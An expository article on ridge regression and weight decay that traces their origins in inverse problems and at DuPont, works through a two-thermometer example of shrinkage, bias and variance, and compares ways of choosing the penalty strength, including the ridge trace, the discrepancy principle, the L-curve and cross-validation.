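# Ridge regression and weight decay: how penalties on parameter norms work, and where norms stop predicting generalisation

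## What a norm penalty is and where it came from

A norm penalty is a term added to the quantity that a fitting procedure minimises. It grows with the size of the model's parameters, so the procedure keeps a parameter large only if that improves the match to the data by more than it adds to the penalty. The best-known forms are ridge regression and the lasso, which statisticians use mostly on linear models, and weight decay, which is the usual form in neural networks.

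Parameters are the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training. They are called coefficients in linear regression and weights in a neural network. Training means choosing parameter values that make a loss small. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model's outputs miss the training examples. In linear regression it is usually the squared error, ‖y − Xβ‖², where X is the data matrix, with a row for every example and a column for every input variable, y holds the observed outcomes, and β holds the coefficients. The notation ‖·‖² means the sum of the squares of the entries. Minimising the squared error alone is called ordinary least squares.

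The purpose of training a model is to get accurate predictions on new data. The training examples contain measurement errors and coincidences as well as the pattern to be learned, and a flexible model can fit the errors along with the pattern. It then does worse on new data than its training loss suggests, which is called overfitting. The generalisation gap measures this as the model's error on new data minus its error on the training data.

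### Large coefficients that cancel

Suppose two thermometers hang in the same vat and y is the sum of their readings, so both true coefficients equal 1. An engineer measures y three times on Monday and three times on Tuesday, at the same thermometer readings. Two of the three measurements each day are off by 0.09.

| x₁ | x₂ | true y | Monday's y | Tuesday's y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 2.01 | 2.10 | 1.92 |
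| 2 | 1.99 | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.08 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Least squares gives the coefficients −8 and 10 on Monday's data, and 10 and −8 on Tuesday's. Both fits have zero training loss, but neither is a useful description of the vat. The two columns differ by at most 0.01, so a fit can reproduce an error of 0.09 only by multiplying that difference by something large. The effects of the two large coefficients nearly cancel when the thermometers agree this closely, but not when they disagree a little more. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2.2, the true answer is 4.2, but Monday's fit gives 6.0 and Tuesday's gives 2.4.

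A norm measures the overall size of a set of parameters. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. Monday's fit has an L2 norm of 12.8 and an L1 norm of 18, against 1.4 and 2 for the true coefficients. Ridge regression adds the squared L2 norm to the squared error, multiplied by a penalty strength λ:

minimise ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

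The lasso uses the L1 norm in the same place. With λ = 0.1, Monday's unpenalised fit scores 0 + 0.1 × 164 = 16.4 on the ridge objective. The lowest possible score is 0.21, at coefficients of 0.98 and 1.00, which raise the squared error from zero to only 0.016. With the same penalty, Tuesday's data give coefficients of 1.01 and 0.99. The prediction at the new reading is now 4.17 from Monday's data and 4.20 from Tuesday's.

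The example favours the penalty, though. If the true coefficients had been −8 and 10, error-free measurements would have produced exactly the numbers in Monday's column, and ridge regression would still have returned 0.98 and 1.00, which would have been badly wrong. Three rows of data can't distinguish the two cases, so anyone who adds the penalty assumes that small coefficients are the likelier explanation.

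The same bet has another form, a hard limit on the norm:

minimise ‖y − Xβ‖² subject to ‖β‖ ≤ R

Every penalised solution also minimises the squared error among all coefficients whose norm is at most R, where R is the norm of the penalised solution. Any coefficients within that limit that had a lower squared error would also have a lower penalised score, but the penalised solution already has the lowest. This argument works for any loss. The converse, that every limit tight enough to change the solution corresponds to some λ, holds for squared error because that loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but it can fail for neural networks. A larger λ means a smaller R, but the R that matches a given λ depends on the data. For example, λ = 0.1 corresponds to a limit of 1.40 on Monday's data and 1.41 on Tuesday's.

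### Inverse problems

Several people arrived at this formula between the 1940s and the 1960s, most of them with no interest in overfitting. Andrey Tikhonov, a Soviet mathematician and geophysicist, considered in *On the Stability of Inverse Problems* (1943) how to infer the structure of the Earth's crust from a gravitational or electric field at the surface. Computing the field from the structure is routine, but inferring the structure from the field is an inverse problem. Geophysicists handled it by selection, computing the fields of many candidate structures and keeping one whose field came close to the observations. That procedure makes sense only if similar fields imply similar structures, which is often not the case.

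In 1923, the mathematician Jacques Hadamard distinguished well-posed problems from ill-posed ones. A problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes only slightly when the data change slightly; otherwise it is ill-posed. Hadamard held that every problem from physics or engineering must be well-posed. According to *Ill-posed problems* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, this view cast doubt on whether ill-posed problems were worth studying.

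Tikhonov restricted the candidates. If they form a compact set (roughly, one whose members can't grow without limit or oscillate ever more finely), and no two of them produce the same field, then the backward step is stable. His example was a buried body of uniform density. The step is stable if the body lies inside a known bounded region, has a surface that every ray from its centre of gravity crosses once, and has slopes below some fixed bound. Removing either the bound on position or the bound on slopes makes the step unstable.

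The 1943 paper contains no penalty. As *Regularização, aprendizagem profunda e interdisciplinaridade em problemas inversos mal-postos* (2025) points out, Tikhonov showed that a stable solution was possible but did not describe a method for finding one. *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (2018) sketches the missing step, which is to use balls as the restricted sets, so that the radius becomes an adjustable setting, like R above. Tikhonov supplied the method twenty years later in two four-page notes, *On the solution of ill-posed problems and the method of regularization* (1963) and *On the regularization of ill-posed problems* (1963).

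Tikhonov's method starts from the size of the measurement error. Among the many solutions that fit the data to within that error, it picks the one with the smallest value of some "stabilising" quantity, such as the squared norm. A Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for minimising one quantity while holding another fixed, turns this into minimising the misfit plus a constant times the stabiliser. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the squared norm as a suitable stabiliser for a badly conditioned linear system, where small changes in the data cause large changes in the solution, and this choice produces the ridge objective. Because the method limits the misfit rather than the norm, the penalty strength can be set by adjusting it until the misfit equals the known measurement error.

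David Phillips arrived at the same idea in parallel with Tikhonov, in *A Technique for the Numerical Solution of Certain Integral Equations* (1962), so part of the literature calls the method Tikhonov–Phillips regularisation. Regularisation is the general word for changing a problem so that its solution becomes stable or generalises better. In the equations Phillips studied, the measured function is a blurred average of the unknown one. Blurring nearly wipes out fine detail, so undoing the blur magnifies fine detail enormously, including measurement errors.

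### The same diagonal for other reasons

Setting the derivative of the ridge objective to zero gives the solution in closed form:

β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Ordinary least squares has the same formula without λI, the matrix with λ down its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding a constant to that diagonal is older than Tikhonov's method. *A Method for the Solution of Certain Non-Linear Problems in Least Squares* (Levenberg, 1944) used it to fit curves that depend non-linearly on their parameters. The standard procedure replaced the curve with a straight-line approximation around a current guess, then took the least-squares solution as the next guess. Sometimes this moved the guess so far that the approximation no longer held and the fit got worse. Levenberg's "damped least squares" minimises the approximate squared error plus the squared length of the move, which adds a positive constant to the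 diagonal. Levenberg also proved that strong enough damping always reduces the true squared error, unless the starting point is stationary.

Levenberg's penalty resembles ridge regression, but it applies to the distance from the current guess, which is updated at every iteration, rather than to the size of the parameters. As the procedure converges, the steps shrink to zero, and so does the penalty. The final parameters can therefore be as large as fitting the data requires, and damping would not help with the vat.

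Manus Foster derived the ridge formula from signal processing in *An Application of the Wiener-Kolmogorov Smoothing Theory to Matrix Inversion* (1961). Wiener–Kolmogorov theory concerns the best linear filter for recovering a random signal from noise. If the unknown coefficients are treated as the signal, each with mean zero and variance τ², and the measurement errors as noise with variance σ², the filter with the smallest expected squared error is the ridge formula with λ = σ²/τ². This gives λ a meaning that it lacks in Levenberg's work, since the penalty should be stronger when the data are noisier and weaker when the coefficients tend to be large. The formula can also be used without assuming that the coefficients are random. *Low Complexity Regularization of Linear Inverse Problems* (2014) places no randomness on the unknowns and treats the penalty as a preference among solutions.

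### Ridges at DuPont

The statistical version came from the chemical industry. Arthur Hoerl, an engineer by training, was DuPont's first statistician, and Robert Kennard joined the company five years after him. In the University of Delaware's *Blue Hens Revolutionize Precursor to Machine Learning*, Hoerl's son Roger, also a statistician, recalls that they were bothered by regressions on chemical data that kept producing negative coefficients where chemistry required positive ones. The inputs moved together, as the two thermometers do.

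Hoerl already had a tool that fitted. In 1959 he had published a way of exploring response surfaces, which are quadratic formulas for, say, the yield of a reaction as a function of temperature, pressure and so on. Hoerl asked where the highest predicted yield lies at a distance R from the current settings, and then traced how that best point moves as R grows. On a surface with a long rising crest the path runs out along it, hence "ridge analysis". Draper (1963), in *"Ridge Analysis" of Response Surfaces*, gave the derivation a cleaner form. Write the surface as b₀ + bᵀx + xᵀBx. The best points on the sphere of radius R satisfy

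(B − μI)x = −b/2

where μ is a Lagrange multiplier. Solving for a chosen R is laborious, so Draper's procedure is to choose μ, solve the linear equations, and read off R afterwards. Values of μ above all the eigenvalues of B (the numbers that describe how the surface curves along its main axes) give the highest point on the sphere, and values below all of them give the lowest.

The squared error is a quadratic function of the coefficients, so it can serve as the surface, with B = XᵀX and b = −2Xᵀy. To find its lowest point at distance R from zero, Draper's equation becomes (XᵀX − μI)β = Xᵀy. Here μ is negative whenever R is shorter than the least-squares solution, and writing λ for −μ gives ridge regression. Hoerl made the connection in a 1962 paper on applying ridge analysis to regression problems, so the name refers to crests on a response surface, not the λs on the diagonal.

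Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, gave a statistical argument for shrinking the coefficients. When the errors have variance σ², the squared length of the least-squares coefficients exceeds the true squared length, on average, by σ² times the sum of 1/d², where the d are the singular values of the data matrix X and the d² are the eigenvalues of XᵀX. A small d corresponds to a combination of inputs that hardly varies in the data. For the thermometers, the smaller d² is about 0.0001, so the squared length is too large by more than 10,000 times σ² on average. Shortening the coefficients along the direction of a small d can remove much of this excess while barely worsening the fit. Hoerl and Kennard showed that their estimate is the shortest coefficient vector for a given squared error on the data and, equivalently, has the smallest squared error for a given length. They also proved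 that there is always some positive λ for which the ridge coefficients have a lower expected squared error than the least-squares coefficients.

Kennard had set out nearly all of this theory in a memorandum that circulated inside DuPont in mid-1963. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1982), Marquardt, a DuPont colleague, recalls holding back a related paper for about a year so that Hoerl and Kennard's could appear first, and pressing them to submit it. Some theoreticians resisted the method because it is biased. An unbiased estimate is right on average over repeated samples, and by 1970 many statisticians treated that as a requirement. But being right on average can guarantee little about any single fit. In the vat example, Monday's −8 and 10 and Tuesday's 10 and −8 average to exactly 1 and 1, though neither day's fit is any good. The critics still had a point because, as Marquardt conceded,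 for any such data set there are true coefficients for which the biased estimates do not beat least squares.

### Different aims behind one formula

Tikhonov and Phillips wanted stability, and Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, still introduces the method as a remedy for a badly conditioned XᵀX. Stability alone is easy to achieve, because an enormous λ gives coefficients near zero whatever the data are, but those coefficients are usually wrong.

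Hoerl and Kennard wanted coefficients that were accurate as well as stable, but these goals can conflict. Casella (1980), in *Minimax Ridge Regression Estimation*, examined ridge-type estimators whose expected squared error never exceeds that of least squares, whatever the true coefficients are. Estimators with this guarantee can lose the stability that first led people to use ridge regression.

Monday's least-squares fit predicts well wherever the thermometers agree. When both read 2.5, it gives 5.0, which is correct. The coefficients −8 and 10 are therefore good enough for someone who only needs predictions under those conditions, but not for an engineer who wants to know the effect of x₁ alone. Hoerl and Kennard had that engineer in mind when they remarked that one could warn users of such a model not to take partial derivatives, "a useless caution in practice". Machine learning has mostly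 pursued prediction, so *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents λ as a setting that trades overfitting against underfitting, to be chosen by testing on held-out data.

After the penalty had passed into neural networks as weight decay, researchers began to use the norm of a trained model to measure its complexity and predict its generalisation gap. The penalty's usefulness does not imply that the norm can do this. For example, if an engineer records temperatures in thousandths of a degree instead of degrees, every coefficient becomes a thousand times smaller, so the norm shrinks even though the predictions stay the same.

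## Fitting a ridge regression: what is shrunk and what it costs

The size of a coefficient depends on the units of its predictor, so a predictor recorded in very small units escapes almost all of the ridge penalty. The usual procedure therefore puts all the predictors on a common scale first:

1. Subtract its mean from each column of X, and subtract the mean of y from y.
2. Divide each column of X by a measure of its spread, usually its standard deviation.
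3. Choose λ and solve (XᵀX + λI)β = Xᵀy.
4. Divide each coefficient by the number that divided its column. This returns it to the original units.
5. Compute the intercept as the mean of y minus the sum, over all columns, of the column's original mean times its coefficient.

The intercept is the model's constant term, which the vat example did not have. As Hastie notes, analysts don't usually penalise it, and they keep it out of the penalty by centring the data. For any β, the formula in step 5 gives the intercept with the smallest squared error, and substituting it back leaves a problem in the centred data with no intercept. If the penalty included the intercept, adding 273 to every y to convert from Celsius to kelvin would not raise every prediction by 273.

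The scaling convention also changes the meaning of λ. Hoerl and Kennard scaled their columns so that XᵀX was a correlation matrix, with ones on the diagonal. Dividing each column by its standard deviation instead puts n, the number of examples, on the diagonal, so λ must be n times as large to give the same fit.

Dividing predictors by their standard deviations also changes how much ridge regression shrinks each coefficient. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) studies predictors that are either 0 or 1. Its formulas imply that, for uncorrelated predictors and noiseless data, ridge regression multiplies a true coefficient by nν/(nν + λs²), where s is the number the column is divided by and ν is the column's variance before that division. With 100 examples, λ = 10 and no rescaling, the coefficient keeps 71% of its value if half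 of the examples are ones, but 16% if only two are. Dividing by the standard deviation raises both figures to 91%, but it also makes the variance of the rare predictor's coefficient about thirty times larger, because that coefficient depends on only two ones. The extra noise is worth accepting if rare predictors are expected to have effects as large as common ones, but not if the aim is to ignore weakly supported effects.

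### Shrinkage by direction

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, and that of the data matrix, X = UDVᵀ, shows what the penalty does to the fit. The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of the predictors. The columns u₁, u₂, … of U are perpendicular unit vectors with one entry per example, and D is a diagonal matrix of the singular values d₁, d₂, …. When the data are centred, the v's are the principal directions: v₁ is the direction in which the data vary most, v₂ is the one in which they vary most among those perpendicular to v₁, and so on. The sum of squares of the data along vⱼ is dⱼ².

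Since UᵀU and VVᵀ are identity matrices,

XᵀX + λI = V(D² + λI)Vᵀ

The matrix in the middle is diagonal, so inverting it only means inverting each entry. Multiplying the inverse by Xᵀy = VDUᵀy gives the ridge solution as a sum over directions:

β = Σ vⱼ · dⱼ/(dⱼ² + λ) · uⱼᵀy

Least squares has 1/dⱼ in place of dⱼ/(dⱼ² + λ). Ridge regression therefore takes the least-squares solution and multiplies its component along each vⱼ by a shrinkage factor:

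dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + λ)

The factor is close to 1 where dⱼ² is much larger than λ, one half where they are equal, and close to 0 where dⱼ² is much smaller. For the thermometers in the vat, d² is about 28 along the direction in which the readings rise together, and about 0.0001 along the direction in which one rises while the other falls. With λ = 0.1, the factors are 0.996 and 0.001. The penalty therefore removes nearly all of the difference between Monday's coefficients, −8 and 10, but barely changes their sum.

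A related method, principal component regression, keeps the components with the largest singular values and drops the rest. In *Lecture notes on ridge regression*, van Wieringen (2015) describes it as applying a threshold to the singular values in place of ridge regression's smooth curve. In ridge regression, the components along the principal directions shrink steadily as λ increases, but van Wieringen warns that an individual coefficient can grow in size, even though the norm of the whole vector always falls. Monday's coefficient for x₁, for example, rises from −8 through zero to 0.98 before a very large λ brings it back towards zero.

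Ridge regression spreads a shared effect across correlated predictors. If two columns are identical and their total effect is 2, least squares can't determine their individual coefficients, because (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−8, 10) all fit equally well. The ridge penalties on these pairs are 4λ, 2λ and 164λ, so ridge favours the even split.

### Effective degrees of freedom

A least-squares fit with p coefficients has p degrees of freedom. A ridge fit has p coefficients too, but some of them are hardly free to move. Its effective degrees of freedom are the sum of the shrinkage factors:

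df(λ) = Σ dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + λ)

This falls from p at λ = 0 towards 0 as λ grows. An unpenalised intercept adds one.

The sum of the shrinkage factors follows from a more general definition of degrees of freedom, which van Wieringen takes from the statistician Bradley Efron. Under this definition, the degrees of freedom are the sum of the covariances between each observation and its fitted value, divided by the noise variance σ². A flexible model follows each observation closely, including its noise, so the covariances are large. The fitted values of a ridge regression are Hy, with H = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ, so the covariance for observation i is σ² times the i-th diagonal entry of H. The sum of these diagonal entries equals the sum of the shrinkage factors.

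*A semi-automatic method to guide the choice of ridge parameter* (2012) lists two other definitions of degrees of freedom: the diagonal sum of HHᵀ, which measures the variance of the fitted values, and the diagonal sum of 2H − HHᵀ, which is used to estimate the noise variance. All three definitions equal p for least squares but differ when λ is positive, so two programs can correctly report different degrees of freedom for the same fit.

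### Bias and variance

Suppose the linear model is correct and the errors are uncorrelated, with variance σ². Write αⱼ for the component of the true coefficients along vⱼ. Then uⱼᵀy equals dⱼαⱼ plus noise of variance σ², and ridge regression multiplies this by dⱼ/(dⱼ² + λ). The estimate along vⱼ is too small by λαⱼ/(dⱼ² + λ) on average, which is its bias, and its variance is σ²dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + λ)². Squaring the bias, adding the variance and summing over directions gives the expected squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients:

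error(λ) = Σ λ²αⱼ²/(dⱼ² + λ)² + σ² Σ dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + λ)²

*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains the trade-off between bias and variance using the two extremes of λ. At λ = 0 there is no bias, and the error is σ² times the sum of 1/dⱼ². At λ = ∞ every coefficient is zero, so there is no variance, and the error is the squared length of the true coefficients. The Gauss–Markov theorem states that least squares has the smallest variance of any unbiased linear estimate. Ridge estimates are biased, so the theorem does not rule out a lower error at some λ between the extremes.

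Hoerl and Kennard's theorem is that a lower error in between always exists. The proof takes one derivative:

error′(λ) = 2 Σ dⱼ²(λαⱼ² − σ²)/(dⱼ² + λ)³

Each term has the same sign as λαⱼ² − σ², so every term is negative when λ is below σ²/α²max, where α²max is the largest of the αⱼ². The error therefore falls as λ rises from 0 to σ²/α²max, and any positive λ in that range gives a lower error than least squares. This happens because, near λ = 0, the squared bias grows only like λ² while the variance falls roughly linearly.

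The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and larger values of λ often do much better. Van Wieringen also cites Theobald's 1974 proof that ridge regression beats least squares for any λ below 2σ²/‖β‖², where β is the true coefficient vector. The result covers the error in every linear combination of the coefficients as well as their total error, so it also applies to the prediction at any new point.

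An analyst can't use either condition to choose λ, since both depend on the true coefficients. As the true coefficients grow, the range of safe λ values shrinks towards zero. Hoerl and Kennard acknowledged this and replied that coefficients are never unbounded in practice. That argument is reasonable for a chemical process whose engineers know roughly how large an effect can be. The proof also assumes λ is fixed in advance, so it does not cover a λ estimated from the same data.

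### The same data with two different truths

Suppose two predictors have a correlation of 0.98 and the noise variance is 0.01. Each predictor's column has length one, so XᵀX has ones on the diagonal and 0.98 off it. The principal directions are the sum direction, (1, 1)/√2, with d² = 1.98, and the difference direction, (1, −1)/√2, with d² = 0.02. Whatever the true coefficients are, least squares has a total error of 0.01 × (1/1.98 + 1/0.02) = 0.505, and nearly all of it comes from the difference direction.

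| True coefficients | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 0.005 | Ridge, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.505 | 0.325 | 0.023 |
| (1, −1) | 0.505 | 0.405 | 1.407 |

With λ = 0.1, the shrinkage factors are 0.95 for the sum direction and 0.17 for the difference direction, and the effective degrees of freedom are 1.12. The variance falls from 0.505 to 0.018 in both rows. True coefficients of (1, 1) lie entirely along the sum direction, so the squared bias is only 0.005. Coefficients of (1, −1) lie entirely along the difference direction, so the average estimate shrinks to (0.17, −0.17) and the squared bias is 1.389. In that case the ridge fit is not much better than setting both coefficients to zero, which would give an error of 2.

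Hoerl and Kennard's bound is 0.01/2 = 0.005 in both rows. For (1, −1), the best λ is almost exactly this value, so no ridge fit can get the error much below 0.405. For (1, 1), the best λ is about 0.13, which gives an error of 0.021. The best λ differs by a factor of 27 between the rows, although the predictors, the noise and the length of the true coefficient vector are the same.

Using a strong ridge penalty therefore amounts to assuming that the signal lies in the directions in which the data vary most. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, show the same dependence for prediction error. They simulated ten examples of five predictors with different variances and pointed the true coefficients along each principal direction in turn. The best λ changed every time because, by their formula, it equals σ² divided by a weighted average of the αⱼ². The weights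 depend on the singular values and on λ itself, so Timmermans and Alvarez solve for λ by iteration.

This assumption is often sensible. Two thermometers in one vat correlate because they measure the same temperature, and most outcomes depend on that shared temperature. But heat flow between two nearby points depends on the difference between their temperatures, and a strong ridge penalty would remove most of that effect. An analyst who suspects that the difference matters can replace the two predictors with their sum and their difference, each scaled to length one. With λ = 0.1, the fit then keeps 91% of the difference effect, and the total error for (1, −1) falls from 1.407 to 0.434.

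How much harm ridge regression does when the truth is (1, −1) depends on the purpose of the fit. Multiplying each direction's error by dⱼ² and summing gives the total error in the fitted values. This is 0.020 for least squares. For ridge regression with λ = 0.1, it is 0.018 if the truth is (1, 1) and 0.037 if it is (1, −1). For predictions at points like those in the data, a truth of (1, −1) therefore only doubles a small error. The harm is much greater for anyone who reads the coefficients as effects. Confidence intervals that account only for the variance make this worse, as van Wieringen points out. If the truth is (1, −1), a typical 95% interval of this kind for the first coefficient runs from −0.02 to 0.36, although the true value is 1.

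Leaving predictors unscaled can make ridge estimates worse than least squares when they would otherwise have been better. Suppose the truth is (1, 1), but someone records x₂ in millimetres instead of centimetres and skips step 2. The column for x₂ becomes ten times longer, so its coefficient need only be a tenth as large, and the penalty on any given effect of x₂ falls by a factor of 100. With λ = 0.1, the average coefficients, converted back to centimetres, go from (0.95, 0.95) to (0.30, 1.69). The fit has moved most of the effect of x₁ onto x₂ because the penalty there is smaller. The squared bias alone is now 0.97, nearly twice the total error of least squares.

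### The penalty as a prior

Foster's value of λ from signal processing, the noise variance over the variance of the coefficients, has a Bayesian reading. Suppose that, before seeing the data, an analyst believes that the coefficients are independent draws from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean zero and variance τ². This belief is called the prior. If the noise is Gaussian as well, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of β after seeing the data, and its negative logarithm is, up to a constant,

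‖y − Xβ‖²/(2σ²) + ‖β‖²/(2τ²)

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². The ridge solution is therefore the most probable β, and it is also the average β, since the resulting distribution is Gaussian too. (Replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace distribution gives the lasso penalty.)

*Mathematics of Data Science* rewrites the shrinkage factor in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio. The signal along vⱼ has variance dⱼ²τ² and the noise has variance σ², so their ratio is dⱼ²/λ, and the factor equals ratio/(1 + ratio). With λ = 0.1, the ratio is 19.8 for the sum direction and 0.2 for the difference direction.

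The prior has the same spread in every direction, so it does not favour high-variance directions, and (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally probable under it. With σ² = 0.01, choosing λ = 0.1 means assuming τ² = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.32. Both pairs of coefficients have length 1.41, about 4.5 standard deviations from zero, so they are much larger than the prior assumes. The data are informative enough to correct this along the sum direction, but not along the difference direction. Setting τ² = 1, which matches the coefficients' size, gives λ = 0.01. The error is then 0.227 for (1, 1) and 0.449 for (1, −1), and ridge regression beats least squares in both cases. The penalty is therefore risky mainly when λ is too large for the actual size of the coefficients.

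### The penalty as artificial data

A ridge fit is also an ordinary least-squares fit to a larger data set. Hastie adds p rows to the centred data. Row j has √λ in column j, zeros in the other columns, and a response of 0. The squared error on that row is λβⱼ², so the new rows together add the ridge penalty, λ‖β‖², to the sum of squares. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) credits this interpretation to Marquardt, who described the added rows as fictitious observations with uncorrelated predictors and an outcome of zero.

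In the example with λ = 0.1, the added rows are (0.316, 0) and (0, 0.316), both with y = 0. Each represents an invented experiment in which one predictor changed alone and the outcome stayed the same. The real data contain almost no such experiments, because the predictors nearly always move together. Along the difference direction, the real data contribute 0.02 to the sum of squares and the invented rows contribute 0.1. The invented rows therefore account for five sixths of the total in that direction, compared with about 5% along the sum direction.

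This lets users run ridge regression in software that only does least squares. They have to switch off the intercept and ignore the standard errors, because the program counts the invented rows as observations. Hastie also describes a random version, which replaces each example with many copies that keep the original y but have noise of variance λ/n added to their inputs. As the number of copies grows, the least squares solution on the copies approaches the ridge solution. The noise makes the fit less sensitive to small differences between the inputs.

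### Shrinking every direction equally

In 1961, nine years before Hoerl and Kennard's paper, Willard James and Charles Stein published a different way to shrink an estimate. For regression, their formula multiplies the whole least-squares vector b by one number:

1 − (p − 2)σ²/‖Xb‖²

With three or more coefficients and Gaussian noise, this estimator has a lower expected squared error in the fitted values than least squares, whatever the true coefficients are. Ridge regression with a fixed λ has no such guarantee, as the (1, −1) case shows.

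But James–Stein shrinkage doesn't specifically address collinearity. Multiplying Monday's −8 and 10 by a common factor preserves their opposite signs and their ratio, and a factor small enough to make their difference reasonable would make their sum far too small. In a simulation with 100 examples and 54 predictors, Hastie found that the least-squares coefficients were erratic, that ridge regression with a well-chosen λ brought them much closer to the true values, and that the James–Stein estimates did poorly. Given Casella's result, modifying ridge regression to have the James–Stein guarantee would probably sacrifice the stability that made it attractive, so choosing a λ that suits the data is better protection.

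## Choosing the strength of a ridge penalty

The best λ depends on the noise variance and the true coefficients, and an analyst usually knows neither. Practical methods instead use, for example, a judgement about which coefficients are plausible, an estimate of the measurement error, or a test on data not used in the fit. These methods can choose very different values of λ, and those below choose values from 0 to about 0.1 for Monday's three measurements from the vat.

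### The ridge trace, the discrepancy principle and the L-curve

Hoerl and Kennard recommended the ridge trace, a plot of every coefficient against λ. Monday's coefficients are −8 and 10 at λ = 0, 0.21 and 1.79 at λ = 0.001, 0.91 and 1.08 at λ = 0.01, and 0.98 and 1.00 at λ = 0.1. Hoerl and Kennard looked for a λ at which the coefficients have settled, none is implausibly large, any signs that looked wrong at λ = 0 have reversed, and the squared error is still reasonable. These criteria suggest about 0.1 here, because the coefficients barely change after that, while the squared error is five times larger by λ = 1.

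Hoerl and Kennard did not think an automatic rule could replace this judgement. People who know a chemical process can often recognise an impossible coefficient but would struggle to write everything they know as a mathematical constraint. Without such knowledge, an analyst can tell from the trace where the coefficients are stable but not whether they are right.

The discrepancy principle, named after the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Morozov, sets λ by matching the misfit to the known measurement error, as described for Tikhonov's method. With n examples, this means increasing λ until the sum of squared errors equals nσ². Monday's errors have a sum of squares of 0.0162, which gives λ = 0.09.

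This works only if the estimate of the noise level is accurate. Between λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the squared error on Monday's data rises only from 0.013 to 0.016, so a small change in the target changes λ a lot. An engineer who underestimates the noise level by 20% gets λ = 0.0004, with coefficients of −0.67 and 2.67. Even with the right noise level, the principle tends to shrink the coefficients too much, because any fit absorbs some of the noise, and a good one therefore has a squared error somewhat below the target of nσ².

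The L-curve method, which Per Christian Hansen popularised in the early 1990s, can be used without knowing the noise level. It plots the logarithm of the coefficients' norm against the logarithm of the misfit, ‖y − Xβ‖, for many values of λ. Raising a small λ cuts the norm sharply and hardly affects the misfit, while raising a large λ mostly increases the misfit, so the curve is roughly L-shaped. The chosen λ is the one at the corner. On Monday's data this is near λ = 0.02, where the coefficients are 0.95 and 1.04. But the corner isn't guaranteed to give the lowest prediction error, and some curves bend too gradually to have a clear corner. In 1996 Curtis Vogel showed that, for some problems, the solution at the corner does not approach the truth even as the amount of data grows without limit.

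### Cross-validation

Cross-validation estimates prediction error directly. The leave-one-out version removes one example, fits the model to the rest, predicts the missing outcome, and repeats this for every example. It selects the λ with the smallest average squared error across these predictions.

This seems to require n separate fits for each λ, but for ridge regression one is enough. Hastie gives a short derivation, due to Gene Golub, Michael Heath and Grace Wahba. Let y*ᵢ be the prediction for example i from the fit that omitted it. Now put example i back, but with y*ᵢ as its outcome. The fit stays the same, because it already passes through this point exactly. Ridge predictions are linear in the outcomes, ŷ = Hy with H = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ, so changing the i-th outcome from yᵢ to y*ᵢ changes the i-th prediction by Hᵢᵢ times the difference:

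y*ᵢ = ŷᵢ − Hᵢᵢyᵢ + Hᵢᵢy*ᵢ

Rearranging gives the leave-one-out error in terms of the ordinary fit to all the data:

yᵢ − y*ᵢ = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − Hᵢᵢ)

The denominator corrects for how strongly each example influences its own prediction. The formula is exact, and one singular value decomposition of X is enough to evaluate it for every λ.

On Monday's data, leave-one-out cross-validation selects λ = 0, because any two of the three rows determine the coefficients −8 and 10, which predict the third row perfectly. The two measurement errors are, by chance, proportional to the difference between the thermometers, so they look like a real effect. On Tuesday's measurements, Monday's unpenalised fit does worse than the fit with λ = 0.1, with a squared error of 0.065 compared with 0.021.

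The same failure that occurs with three examples can occur in large data sets when examples share errors. If every measurement appears twice, removing one copy leaves the other in the training data, so a fit that reproduces the noise scores well in cross-validation. The usual remedy is to leave out whole groups, such as all the measurements from one day.

Golub, Heath and Wahba proposed generalised cross-validation in *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter* (1979). It replaces each Hᵢᵢ with their average, which is the effective degrees of freedom divided by n:

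GCV(λ) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / (1 − df(λ)/n)²

The average is simpler to compute, and it also helps when single examples carry unique information. Suppose each example depends on a different coefficient. Leaving one out removes all the information about its coefficient, so ridge regression predicts zero for that example at every λ. The leave-one-out score is then the same for every λ and can't be used to choose one. The generalised score still varies with λ if the examples differ in how strongly they depend on their coefficients. Like the leave-one-out score, it can be computed without knowing the noise variance, and it also leads to λ = 0 on Monday's data.

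In Hastie's simulation with 100 examples and 54 predictors, the true linear function accounted for 77% of the outcome's variance. Prediction error was lowest at a log λ of about −4, and leave-one-out cross-validation chose a larger λ, a choice Hastie considers reasonable. Modest misses like this usually do little harm, because the error changes slowly near its minimum. In the earlier example of two predictors with a correlation of 0.98 and true coefficients of (1, 1), halving or doubling the best λ raises the total error from 0.021 to about 0.034, compared with 0.505 for least squares.

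Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) proved in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that ridge regression tuned by either version of cross-validation comes to predict as well as it would with the best λ, as the numbers of examples and predictors grow in proportion. Their proof assumes that the linear model is correct, that the predictors are independent with equal variance, and that the true coefficients have no preferred direction.

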